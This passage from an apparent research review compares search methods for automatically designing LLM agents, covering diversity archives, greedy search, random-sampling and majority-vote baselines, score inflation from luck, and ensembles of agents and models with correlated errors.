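Zou and colleagues also correlated diversity with performance on each problem. They found positive correlations on five of the eight, counting p-values up to 0.15. The figures for six of the problems are:

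| Problem | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 0.84 | 0.0002 |
| Learning from few examples | 0.63 | 0.012 |
| Fairness | 0.53 | 0.052 |
| Representation learning | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Privacy | −0.13 | 0.65 |
| Estimating causal effects | −0.20 | 0.47 |

The p-values are consistent with 14 or 15 runs per problem, or about three per system. Differences in how long the systems ran could produce correlations like these. Claude Code often stopped early, so it had fewer steps in which to vary its code. It also had fewer chances at a good score, because the benchmark counts the best result from any step. In continual learning, the problem with the strongest correlation, Claude Code completed only 2% of its steps and scored below the starting code.

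Varied code is also not the same as original ideas. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, The AI Scientist with GPT-5.4 produced the least original ideas of any system tested.

A larger study under the same name, *FML-bench* (May 2026), however, found no significant association between the diversity of an agent's solutions and its final performance. It compared six agents on 18 problems and gave them the same supporting software, so that they differed mainly in search strategy. Agents did better when they made progress early and explored in a consistent direction. Greedy search tended to do better on problems with many available improvements, and broader search tended to do better where improvements were rare. The study removed the agents' own code editors, which may have weakened some agents, but it is still a better test than the earlier comparison, in which one agent completed 7% of its steps and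 another completed 100%.

### An agent that stayed close to its last success

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that spent about ten weeks trying to improve an unusual neural network for recognising images. The agent tested roughly a hundred ideas, one at a time. It kept a change if accuracy rose above the best so far and otherwise undid it.

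The first idea produced about 80% of the total gain on the first dataset. Later, only six of 29 consecutive ideas helped, by an average of 0.17 points. Most of the 29 were small changes to settings. The researchers then gave the agent access to published papers and explicitly allowed it to change the code. The share of ideas that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%, so better designs had been available while the agent was trying those 29 ideas. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear whether the papers or the new instructions made the difference.

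The same pattern appeared on a harder dataset. After one success, the agent's next five ideas were all narrow variations on it, and all failed. During this stretch the agent called for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" in its notes, but it kept proposing changes of the same kind. It never returned to a design it had abandoned.

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this behaviour to the workflow, which is a greedy search because it keeps a change only if it improves on the best version so far. This explains why the agent always started from its latest success, but not fully why its steps were so small, since the rule would also have accepted a radical change that raised accuracy. They attribute some of the caution to the language model itself, which returned to safe ideas after a bold one failed, even when the instructions allowed another bold attempt.

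Their division between the two causes is a judgement based on one run. They suggest reserving some attempts for untried directions, requiring a completely new mechanism at regular intervals, and developing several designs in parallel, but have not tested any of these.

### From research ideas to agent designs

Like these research tasks, a search for LLM agents tests many candidates and usually keeps one, so a varied set of attempts can succeed even if most of them fail. A meta-agent can also get stuck on an approach that doesn't run, like the plot-drawing agents in Gideoni and colleagues' test. Asking for a different approach after such a failure would probably help for the same reason it helped with T5.

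That benefit is probably smaller with current models, because DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025 and newer models are much better at writing and repairing code. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect variety to matter less as protection against failed implementations and perhaps more as a way to explore good solutions, but their experiment could not isolate the second benefit.

Variety in first drafts also differs from variety among parents. The agents on MLE-bench got their variety from instructions, before any selection, and removing it lowered the greedy agent's performance about as much as the other's. A search for agents could get variety the same way, by instructing the meta-agent to write clearly different kinds of designs, and then improve only the best one. None of the archive experiments compared this option with keeping an archive. A direct test would hold the rule for choosing parents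 fixed, ask one meta-agent for similar designs and another for different ones of equal complexity, and compare the best agents on unseen questions.

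## Random sampling and majority voting as rivals to search

The experiments so far mostly compared ways of choosing which earlier agents to build on. A program could also write many agents independently and keep the best, or a user could skip the search and take a majority vote over repeated answers. Gideoni and colleagues tested both options in a paper from February 2026, revised that October. They found that a hand-written majority vote beat both independent sampling and the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve, which nearly tied with each other.

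This challenges both greedy and quality-diversity search. When a small test decides which agent is best, the result depends heavily on luck, and the rule for picking parents may matter little. The challenge is strongest for short searches on exam-style questions and weaker for long searches and for agents that rewrite themselves.

### Two baselines that ignore scores until the end

Independent sampling uses scores only at the end, to pick the highest-scoring program. The second baseline, sequential conditioned sampling, generates programs in batches, and the first batch is sampled independently. For each later batch, the language model is shown a few working programs chosen at random from the previous batch, along with their scores. After a set number of batches, the process can restart with a new independent batch.

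ShinkaEvolve is much more elaborate than either conditioned or independent sampling. It divides its programs among islands, favours some as parents, rejects new code that is too similar to old code, and learns which of several language models to call. It has tens of settings of its own, while conditioned sampling has three and independent sampling has none.

The comparison on nine mathematical bounds gave each method $20 per problem. One baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and the other on six. Restating one problem so that the search covered more functions improved the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482 for all three methods, a bigger gain than any of them had made on the original version.

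Both baselines also did well at writing heuristics for hard optimisation tasks, where they beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten problems. Conditioned sampling beat the greedy research agent AIDE in six of ten Kaggle competitions, but independent sampling did so in only two.

### Fifty agents and a school mathematics exam

For agent design, Gideoni and colleagues tested only independent sampling. Each agent could call GPT-4.1-nano, the answering model, up to ten times per question. The searches chose agents using the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME exam, each asked three times. Gideoni and colleagues then tested the chosen agents on the 2025 exam.

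Independent sampling tested 50 agents and ShinkaEvolve about 60. Hu and colleagues' Meta Agent Search ran up to 90 tests because it can repair an agent and retest it. The hand-written rivals queried the model five or ten times and returned the most common answer.

At first, independent sampling seemed to be the best of the three search methods. But scores for the agents from all three dropped by more than 10 points between the 2024 and 2025 exams, while the majority votes dropped by only about 5 and scored higher than every searched agent in 2025. The 2025 exam was probably harder. The 2024 questions may also have been in the model's training data, since its knowledge cutoff is June 2024.

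Gideoni and colleagues then ran the chosen agents ten times on each exam instead of three. The searched agents' scores on the 2024 exam fell, and the gap between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling disappeared. To compare two agents A and B, they used the probability of improvement:

P(A > B) is the average over pairs of runs, where each pair counts as 1 if A scores higher, ½ if they tie and 0 if B scores higher.

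A value of 0.5 means neither agent tends to win, so ShinkaEvolve's 0.49 against independent sampling is practically a tie, similar to the one between parallel and evolutionary curation at Stanford. The 0.49 compares one agent from each method, so repeating either search could change the result.

The searched agents could also make ten calls, so the majority vote did not win by having a larger computation budget. But AIME suits voting unusually well. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can easily count identical answers, whereas two correct bug fixes may have almost no code in common.

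### How luck inflates the best score

Suppose a search writes 30 agents that all have a true accuracy of 70%, and scores each on 128 questions. The standard error of one score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 128) = 0.040, or about 4 points.

Suppose 30 agents all have a true score of 70%, and their measured scores vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The highest of 30 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the best agent will appear to score about 70 + 2.04 × 4 = 78%.

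This slightly overstates the problem if all the agents answer the same questions. An easy set of questions raises every agent's score without changing which one ranks first. If the results of any two agents have a correlation of 0.375, as in the earlier example of easy and hard questions, only the remaining 62.5% of the variance affects their order, and the expected best score is about 76.5%.

Real agents differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much better. Let s be the standard deviation of the agents' true accuracies, e the standard error of each score, and z the expected maximum for the number of agents (2.04 for 30). If the errors are independent,

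apparent lead over the average agent = z × √(s² + e²),

real lead = apparent lead × s² / (s² + e²).

The table applies this to 30 agents and 128 questions, in percentage points.

| Spread of true accuracies (s) | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's real lead | Real lead of the truly best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 11.6 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 18.3 | 14.6 | 16.3 |

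Scores are a good guide to which agents are better when the agents differ greatly, as they often do early in a search, when some barely work. Once most candidates are competent and similar, luck can account for more than half of the winner's apparent lead.

The same reasoning roughly accounts for the fall on AIME. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it would take more than 60 runs per question to reduce the standard deviation of an agent's score to 0.5 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points with three runs. The best of 50 equally good agents would then score about 5 points too high by chance. Adding the 5 points that the majority votes lost gives an expected fall of about 10 points.

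### Why greedy search is the most exposed

In the example, the agent that scored 78% is no better than the other 29, but greedy search would base every later agent on it. Those agents would also have to beat its inflated score. An agent with a true accuracy of 74% would score above 78% on a fresh set of 128 questions only about one time in seven, so greedy search would usually discard a real improvement of 4 points.

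Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. They studied greedy searches in which a language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions at a time, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher. With 16 questions to guide the search, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unseen questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The larger set also produced better instructions for classifying questions by type, but not for school mathematics.

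Attempts to make greedy search more cautious did not help. One rule chose a winner on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. It scored an average of 1.6 points below ordinary greedy search, a difference within the noise. A lucky score may even help by making a version harder to replace, because most proposed changes were harmful. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were better than the one they would have replaced.

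### What an archive can and cannot correct

If an archive selects parents widely, the other 29 agents can also be chosen, so one lucky score cannot determine the whole search. But if the search returns the agent with the highest score, score inflation from luck still affects the final choice.

Dividing the agents into cells does not solve this. If the 30 equally good agents fall into six cells of five, the winner of each cell scores about 4.7 points too high on average. The best of the six winners is the agent with the highest score overall, so its score is still about 8 points too high.

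Robotics researchers have known about this problem for years. *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies* (2023) points out that ordinary quality-diversity algorithms favour lucky solutions, because each cell keeps whichever solution has scored highest. When *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) re-tested the solutions that MAP-Elites had kept, many performed worse than their original scores.

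Testing every new solution many times was a poor remedy because it also removed unreliable but promising ones before the search could build on them. Re-testing stored solutions periodically worked better. Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, avoided repeated tests by keeping several similar solutions and using their scores to estimate how good each one is. An archive can therefore protect against noise, but only with a mechanism designed for that purpose.

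GEPA's rule of keeping the best prompt for each question has no such mechanism. When Hu and Tang ran GEPA with 16 validation questions on two classification tasks, the reported gain was 38.8 points on one task, where the real gain was 19.2, and 18.8 points on the other, where it was 1.2. Using 256 questions made the reported gains much more accurate but did not produce better prompts. With a fixed budget, the smaller set let GEPA try about ten times as many prompts, which may have made up for the less accurate measurements.

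### Testing the best candidates again

Gideoni and colleagues propose an evaluation cascade, in which every agent takes a small test and only the highest scorers go on to a larger one. For example, a search could run 50 agents through an exam three times each, then run the best ten another ten times each. That makes 250 runs, compared with 500 if every agent took the exam ten times. Gideoni and colleagues likewise estimate that re-testing the top fifth takes half as much evaluation as giving every agent the larger test.

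The winner is the agent with the highest probability of dominance, which is the chance that it comes first when every remaining agent takes the exam once. This agent may not have the highest average score. Suppose one agent always scores 20%, and another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. The first has a lower average but wins nine comparisons out of ten.

With this procedure, independent sampling found an agent that beat every agent chosen without it and did about as well as the ten-way majority vote, which needs no search. Better testing therefore improved the result, while replacing independent sampling with ShinkaEvolve had not. Gideoni and colleagues did not combine the cascade with ShinkaEvolve, so their results don't show which search would do better under reliable testing.

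A cascade still picks its winner by score, so an unbiased estimate of the winner's accuracy needs questions the search has not used. In Hu and Tang's smallest searches, scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 new questions added a tenth to the cost and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

### Where stepping stones may still matter

Defenders of archives can reply that these searches were too short and the tasks too easy. A search of fifty agents has little chance to develop a design that improves results only after several further changes, and there may be few such designs to find for a mathematics exam on which simple voting does well.

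A comparison of program searches partly supports random sampling as a rival to evolutionary search. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) analysed 600 searches using three evolutionary methods on five tasks. An evolutionary step used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample because its prompt included earlier programs. With equal token budgets, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task.

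The other three combinations were all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points in a triangle placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Evolution outperformed independent sampling on this problem by 23% to 28%. Oved and colleagues attribute this to the problem allowing a long series of improvements, so that editing a good program keeps producing better ones. The evolutionary searches were still improving at the largest budget compared, while independent sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks, so longer runs would probably favour evolution more.

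Equal token budgets are less appropriate for agent design, where testing an agent usually costs far more than writing it. If independent sampling produced six times as many agents, testing would cost about six times as much. Gideoni and colleagues' comparison is fairer for agent design because they tested roughly equal numbers of agents.

Hard games also leave more room for improvement. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let an agent revise its own tools, instructions and memory while it played the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. With Claude Opus 4.8, the agent scored 77.5, compared with 43.3 for repeated attempts using a fixed program. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. These results support adapting an agent to a hard task, but they don't show that keeping varied parents helps, because the agent kept revising one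 program and had no archive of alternatives.

A self-modifying agent that gets better at programming can also write better successors, an advantage that independent samples from the starting agent never gain. The Darwin Gödel Machine's greedy version did worse than its archive version, although that comparison probably rests on a single search for each version.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) suggests that a long search does not always need an archive of parents. Its system, AIDE², ran a greedy search for eight days and proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent. It always edited the best version so far and accepted a rewrite only if the rewrite beat that version on hidden evaluations. It accepted seven, the last at step 85. The final agent beat the starting agent on four outside benchmarks and matched or beat a version that engineers had developed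 over two years.

The system was greedy only in choosing which agent to edit, since it could still read its earlier proposals and their grades. A separate, fixed agent wrote the rewrites, so the search did not test whether self-modification compounds. Two repeat searches accepted two and four rewrites. The search was not compared with a version that kept an archive, and one with varied parents might have done better still. An agent accepted at step 47 beat the final agent on two of the four outside benchmarks, which is some evidence for this.

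Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at much larger budgets. They cite later work on mathematical proofs in which a very simple search competed with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. Neither that work nor theirs tested long searches for self-modifying agents.

### Do the gains survive careful re-testing?

Some reported gains largely disappear when researchers check what the winning program does. One task that Oved and colleagues studied was to schedule 300 database transactions as efficiently as possible. An evolutionary method appeared to be five times as good as independent sampling, but its best program scheduled only three of the transactions. Once the researchers required complete schedules, the advantage fell to 2%.

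The ranking of search methods can change when researchers repeat the search. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) ran each of three methods 40 times per task. On a task about moving data between cloud servers, one method had the worst average result per search but the best result when only each method's best search was compared. A user who can run many searches could therefore choose the wrong method by relying on a comparison based on one search per method.

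Wang and colleagues also tested evolved agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, giving each method five attempts per task. When tests could identify a correct solution, the starting agent solved 82.0% of the tasks on average in five independent attempts. The evolutionary search solved 79.0% across its five attempts, and the agent it chose solved 69.7% on one try. In a separate experiment with 34 unseen tasks, the evolved and starting agents both averaged 63.2%.

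*Beneath the Surface* reports more favourable results. It examined 16 agents that GPT-5.4 had evolved with four methods, from two starting agents, on banking and command-line tasks. Each agent attempted every task eight times. The table shows how average accuracy changed from the starting agent. The last row shows a fifth method, AGE, which the researchers developed from their analysis.

| Method | Parent | Average change in accuracy | Settings with a gain, of 4 | Gain on unseen tasks, of 4 |
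|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | Latest agent | +4.5 points | 4 | 4 |
| HyperAgents | Weighted draw from the archive | +4.1 | 4 | 3 |
| GEPA | Best on at least one task | +0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| A-Evolve | Highest scorer | −0.8 | 1 | 2 |
| AGE | Highest scorer, with a new tie-break | +6.0 | 4 | Not given |

Eleven of the 16 agents improved, but only five gains, all from AHE and HyperAgents, were larger than two standard errors. Most of the agents that improved also cost more to run.

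Among the first four methods, greedy selection did worst and always building on the latest agent did best. However, AGE had the largest gain, even though it builds on the highest scorer, as greedy selection does. It revises A-Evolve with better diagnosis of failures, new instructions for making changes, and small additions to the rules for choosing parents and accepting new agents. The quality of diagnosis may therefore matter more than the choice of parent. The comparison favours AGE, though, because its designers had already studied the other methods on the same benchmarks.

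Each of the 16 agents solved some tasks that the starting agent had never solved, and failed on others that the starting agent had solved at least once. Running the starting agent another eight times would also produce some such changes by chance. Still, a higher average can hide real losses, and a search that optimises only the average does not penalise losses that are offset by gains on other tasks.

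In the study's four pools of parents, scores were an inconsistent guide to which parent to choose. On the command-line tasks, the existing selection rules would have picked the parent with the most improved offspring 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 25% for a random draw. On the banking tasks, they would have done so only 9% to 18% of the time. With just two pools for each kind of task, this is weak evidence about any particular rule.

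A stricter rule for accepting agents could also discard good ones. The methods' own rules kept the best candidate in 15 of 16 pools, while a rule that required a higher average and few losses kept it in six. This supports keeping weaker agents in an archive. However, a larger archive is more likely to contain the best agent by chance, and the search must still identify it.

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) is more negative about elaborate search. Smith built a system in which a language model formed a hypothesis, predicted the result, wrote an algorithm, tested it and explained any mismatch. A second agent suggested a radically new approach when progress stopped. The system's algorithm for finding recurring patterns in DNA scored 0.842, compared with 0.803 for a standard tool.

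Smith then registered a plan for removing parts of the system and compared ten versions with independent samples from the same model. Seven did no better than the samples. The full system did worse, despite using seven to eight times as many tokens. The most successful version received only the problem, the required format and its last attempt. On separate data, the best algorithm from any of the loops scored within 0.002 of the best independent sample.

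The experiment covered one task with one language model, GLM-4.7, and its output was an algorithm rather than an agent. Smith interprets the result as support for systems that sample widely, select and recombine, as evolutionary searches do. The experiment shows only that the added reasoning steps were unnecessary here, since none of the ten versions tested whether a diverse population would have helped.

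## Deploying several agents at once and what it does for robustness

A user who keeps a search's whole archive, instead of only its best agent, can run several agents on the same question. This helps only if the agents fail on different questions and there is a way to pick the right answer when they disagree.

Groups of agents usually solve many more tasks between them than any one member does. Picking the right answer from those the members give is harder, and simple majority votes often do worse than the group's best member. Nobody seems to have compared a deployed quality-diversity archive with the agents left by a greedy search, so most of the evidence comes from hand-written agents and from language models answering on their own.

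### What robustness can mean

Papers call a set of agents robust for at least four reasons. The set may stay accurate on new kinds of task, keep working after a change of language model, recover when part of it breaks, or include at least one agent that succeeds where the others fail.

Tests on new tasks and with new models have mostly used a single agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent did well with other models and on another benchmark, but this is no evidence that a varied set of agents would have done better. In Group-Evolving Agents, a working agent helped a faulty one repair its code, but only during the search.

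Shared failure has received far more study. It is also where diversity should matter most, since a backup is useless if it fails whenever the main agent does. But nearly all of this work measures language models or hand-written agents, so it applies only indirectly to agents found by search.

### Voting, judging and routing

Majority voting returns the most common answer, so it needs answers that are easy to compare. It beat every searched agent on the AIME exam. A judge, usually another language model, picks one of the answers. A router sends each question to a single agent, which saves money, but it has to choose the agent before any answers exist.

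All three methods return an answer that some agent gave, so none of them can succeed on a question that every agent fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, expresses the limit as

best possible accuracy = 1 − β,

where β is the share of questions that every member gets wrong. This limit is simply the group's coverage. The most that a group can gain over its best member is therefore the best member's error rate minus β.

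In practice, the gain can be close to zero. On a mix of mostly easy benchmarks, the best of 15 language models scored 92.3% and the group's coverage was 96.7%. Of the four routers Chen tried, one that learned from the wording of the questions scored 90.6% on held-out questions, against 90.1% for the best single model. Two stronger learned routers did worse than the best single model. The fourth router, GPT-5-mini, received a description of every model's strengths and sent all the questions to the same model. The wording of a question apparently gave little indication of which model would answer it correctly.

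Voting can fall even further below the ceiling. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models the same multiple-choice questions. The ceiling was 98.4%, the share of questions that at least one model answered correctly, but the majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

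Lucky guesses can also inflate coverage, the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that all 52 models failed. When the models were asked 79 of those questions without the answer options, every model failed the same 10, so some of the apparent coverage had come from the multiple-choice format.

### Three agents at 65% against one at 70%

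Suppose a user can run either one agent that is right 70% of the time or three agents that are each right 65% of the time. If the three are independent and the vote succeeds when at least two are right, its accuracy is

0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 0.718.

The vote wins by nearly two points. Now suppose that on a share c of the questions all three agents have the same outcome, right 65% of the time, and that they are independent on the rest. The vote's accuracy becomes

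c × 0.65 + (1 − c) × 0.718.

This falls to 70% when c is about 0.27, so the single agent does better if the three share an outcome more often than that. In this simple model, c is also the correlation between any two agents' results.

The threshold depends on why the agents agree. If questions instead vary smoothly in difficulty, with the chance of success following a beta distribution, and the agents answer each question independently, the vote's accuracy falls to 70% at a correlation of only about 0.10. Voting raises accuracy on questions that each agent is more likely to get right than wrong, but lowers it on the hard ones, where the majority is usually wrong.

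Measured correlations are often higher than either threshold. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. The average correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.33 to 0.39 across three datasets.

A standard formula converts such a correlation into a number of independent votes. According to *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), if N agents each have accuracy p and an average correlation of ρ, the share of them that are right has a variance of

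p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

Independent agents would have a variance of p(1 − p) / N, so the correlated group varies as much as a smaller independent group of size

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 give 2.2 effective votes. Adding more such models could not raise this above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Nine-model vote | Best single model |
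|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The vote did not clearly beat the best model on any dataset. Weighting the votes by accuracy barely helped, even when the weights were calculated using the correct answers. However, Kohli defined the correct answer as the majority view of 100 human annotators and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

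### A committee of software agents in 2024

In *Diversity Empowers Intelligence*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) studied ten software agents on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues. Newer agents score much higher, but the study is still one of the clearest examples of how a group of agents could gain a lot, though a judge might secure little of that gain.

The ten agents solved 26.6% of the issues on average. Together they solved 54.3%, but only 4.7% of the issues were solved by all ten. Agents with similar scores were therefore solving quite different issues.

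The committee was GPT-4o, which reviewed each agent's proposed fix. It read the issue and the code before and after the change, explained what the fix did, and scored it from 1 to 10. It usually repeated this ten times per fix, and the fix with the highest average score won. Zhang and colleagues compared the ten agents with three agents run ten times each.

| Group of ten | Average member | Solved by all ten | Coverage | Committee's choice |
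|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different agents | 26.6% | 4.7% | 54.3% | 35.7% |
| Agentless, ten runs | 20.4% | 9.0% | 34.7% | 26.0% |
| Aider, ten runs | 21.7% | 10.7% | 38.0% | 24.7% |
| Moatless Tools, ten runs | 15.9% | 1.0% | 35.3% | 26.3% |

The committee closed about a third of the gap between the average agent and the ceiling. It did better than any of its members, none of which scored above 31%. In a smaller test, a committee of four open-source agents scored 34.3%, while its best member scored 27.3%.

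The evidence that running different agents is better than running one agent repeatedly is weaker than the paper suggests. The ten different agents had the highest coverage, but they were also more accurate on average than any of the agents that were run repeatedly. Relative to average score, ten runs of Moatless Tools gained more coverage than the ten different agents did. The committee also improved slightly more on the average Moatless run than on the average of the ten different agents.

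A committee of five different agents already solved 35.0% of the issues, and a larger one was not much better. The averages imply that the tenth agent solved only about 20% of the issues. Adding it raised coverage by one point and left the committee's score unchanged.

The ten agents also used different language models, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude. Their solutions could have differed because of the models, the programs around them, or chance. In automated agent design, all the agents from one search usually call the same model, so differences between models would not add variety to their solutions.

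### Why agents with different code can share a blind spot

Agents with little in common can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same language model to interpret the question. Suppose a question requires compound interest, but the model uses simple interest. Voter, the invented agent that runs the model five times, will probably get the simple-interest answer in most of its tries. Debugger will write a program that calculates simple interest without crashing, so its repair loop will never start. A third agent, which uses the same model to criticise its answer, may accept the mistake.

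A different design can help if it brings in information the model lacks. An agent with a search tool might find a worked example, and one that runs tests might detect a wrong result. Designs that only rearrange calls to the model have fewer ways to correct the model's errors.

Agent designs that use the same model can still complement each other. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that five designs using GPT-4o solved 184 of 300 software issues between them. The best design solved 147, and 52 issues were solved by all five. However, a fair test would compare the five designs with five runs of the best one, since repeated runs also solve extra issues by chance.

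Agents built on the same model can also complement each other when they use different scaffolds, the programs around the model. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined the logs of such agents on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research. Agents with similar accuracy sometimes failed for quite different reasons, and the scaffold affected which tasks a model could solve. Some such differences may be due to chance, because a single agent's results also vary from run to run.

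The scaffold usually affects overall accuracy less than the model does. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 35 runs on SWE-bench Verified in which every model appeared with at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. The model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14%, and the particular combination of the two for 5%. These estimates are rough, with an interval of 2% to 39% for the scaffold. In a larger set of runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%, respectively.

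*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that the scaffold had an even smaller effect. The task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7%, and the scaffold 0.3%. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. The model Kimi K3, for example, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another.

These figures describe average success, so they do not rule out useful diversity. Two scaffolds could solve the same number of tasks but entirely different ones, and the scaffold's share would still be zero. The value of a committee depends on whether a scaffold helps on some tasks and hurts on others, which neither analysis measures directly.

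### Mixing models

Using several models seems to help when agents would otherwise share the blind spots of one model, but different models also share many failures.

Kim and colleagues also looked at which pairs of models agreed most when both were wrong. On a leaderboard of 349 models, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. But choosing models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors are independent. Two such models, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on over 99% of the questions that both failed.

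The same problem appears in code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed on more varied tests than programs from the same model, but they still failed together far more often than independent programs would. Even when the failed tests differed, the programs often had the same underlying mistake.

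*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) used 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language. Running three versions and taking a majority vote improved reliability on average, despite the mistakes that versions shared. Most of the remaining failures came from a few types of bug that recurred across versions.

An experiment on checking claims shows why mixing model families may achieve less than its effect on correlation suggests. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, this happens at a rate of

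p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

For example, if each model accepts 25% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both accept 13.0% of them. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 11.1%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each model's error rate to 20% lowers it to 9.8%. A modest gain in accuracy can therefore prevent more shared errors than switching to a less correlated pair of models.

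In their main comparison, Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the rate of shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The 15 open-weight models judged fixed claims, a much narrower task than most agents perform.

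Mixing models also tends to bring in weaker members. Chen formed every group of three from the 15 models. On average, a majority vote scored 10 points below the group's best member on a hard benchmark and 2 points below on the easier mix of benchmarks.

When the models were about equally good, however, three answers from different models beat three from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points. The gain ranged from 1 to 5 points across Chen's 60 splits of the data. On competition mathematics, where the models' errors were more strongly correlated, the gain was 2 points and not statistically significant.

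Choosing models for diversity may help further. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed pairs of responses from 38 models to see how much structure they shared, since responses with similar patterns of text take up less space when compressed together. After correcting for length and character frequencies, they chose groups of five models whose responses shared little structure.

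By majority vote, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than groups of equally capable models, and slightly more correct ones. Part of the reduction came from the vote returning no answer when fewer than three models agreed. The measure needs only ordinary responses, not marked test questions, so it could help in choosing models. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested it on agents that use tools.

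Whether mixing models helps more than mixing designs remains uncertain. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) comes close to a direct comparison. It varied the agents' personas, their language models, or both, while fixing the total number of calls. Varying the agents worked better than adding copies of one agent, but a persona is only a description in the prompt, so changing it alters an agent much less than a new program would. The experiment also used three fairly small models.

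Adding a second model seems more likely than adding a second design to correct a gap in knowledge, provided the two models are about equally accurate. A second design may help more when the errors come from the tools or the order of steps. A direct test would compare one design run on several models with several designs run on one model, matching the two groups on average accuracy and number of calls.

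### Learning which specialist should answer

*Adaptive-GEPA* applies GEPA's search to a group of specialist agents and the router that chooses between them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on a mixture of factual questions from HotpotQA, AIME mathematics, private-data tasks and detailed writing instructions.

Each specialist has a program and a short description of what it handles. The router reads a request and these descriptions, then sends the request to one specialist or to a generic fallback. During the search, a language model examines failures and decides whether to write a new specialist, revise a program, or edit the descriptions or the router's instructions. It does not see labels showing which task a request belongs to.

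| System | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic starting program | 52.6 | 59.9 |
| One program for all tasks | 62.5 | 69.8 |
| Learned router and specialists | 70.6 | 71.5 |
| Separate programs, with the task label supplied | 73.0 | 74.9 |

With Qwen3-8B, the search created four specialists, and the router sent each of the 651 test requests to the specialist that matched its task. Choosing a specialist in advance worked much better here than in Chen's test of 15 general-purpose models. This is probably because the requests were easier to tell apart, since recognising a mathematics question is easier than predicting which of two good models will solve it.

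Of the routed system's 8.1-point lead over a single program, 6.0 points came from the private-data task, whose scoring can reward an agent for sending an empty request to the outside model. Without that task, the routed system averaged 63.5 and the single program 60.7. The routed system could also choose fast or extended reasoning for each specialist, while the single program had to use one setting throughout. With GPT-4.1, the gap was only 1.7 points. Chen and colleagues ran the final method with one random seed.

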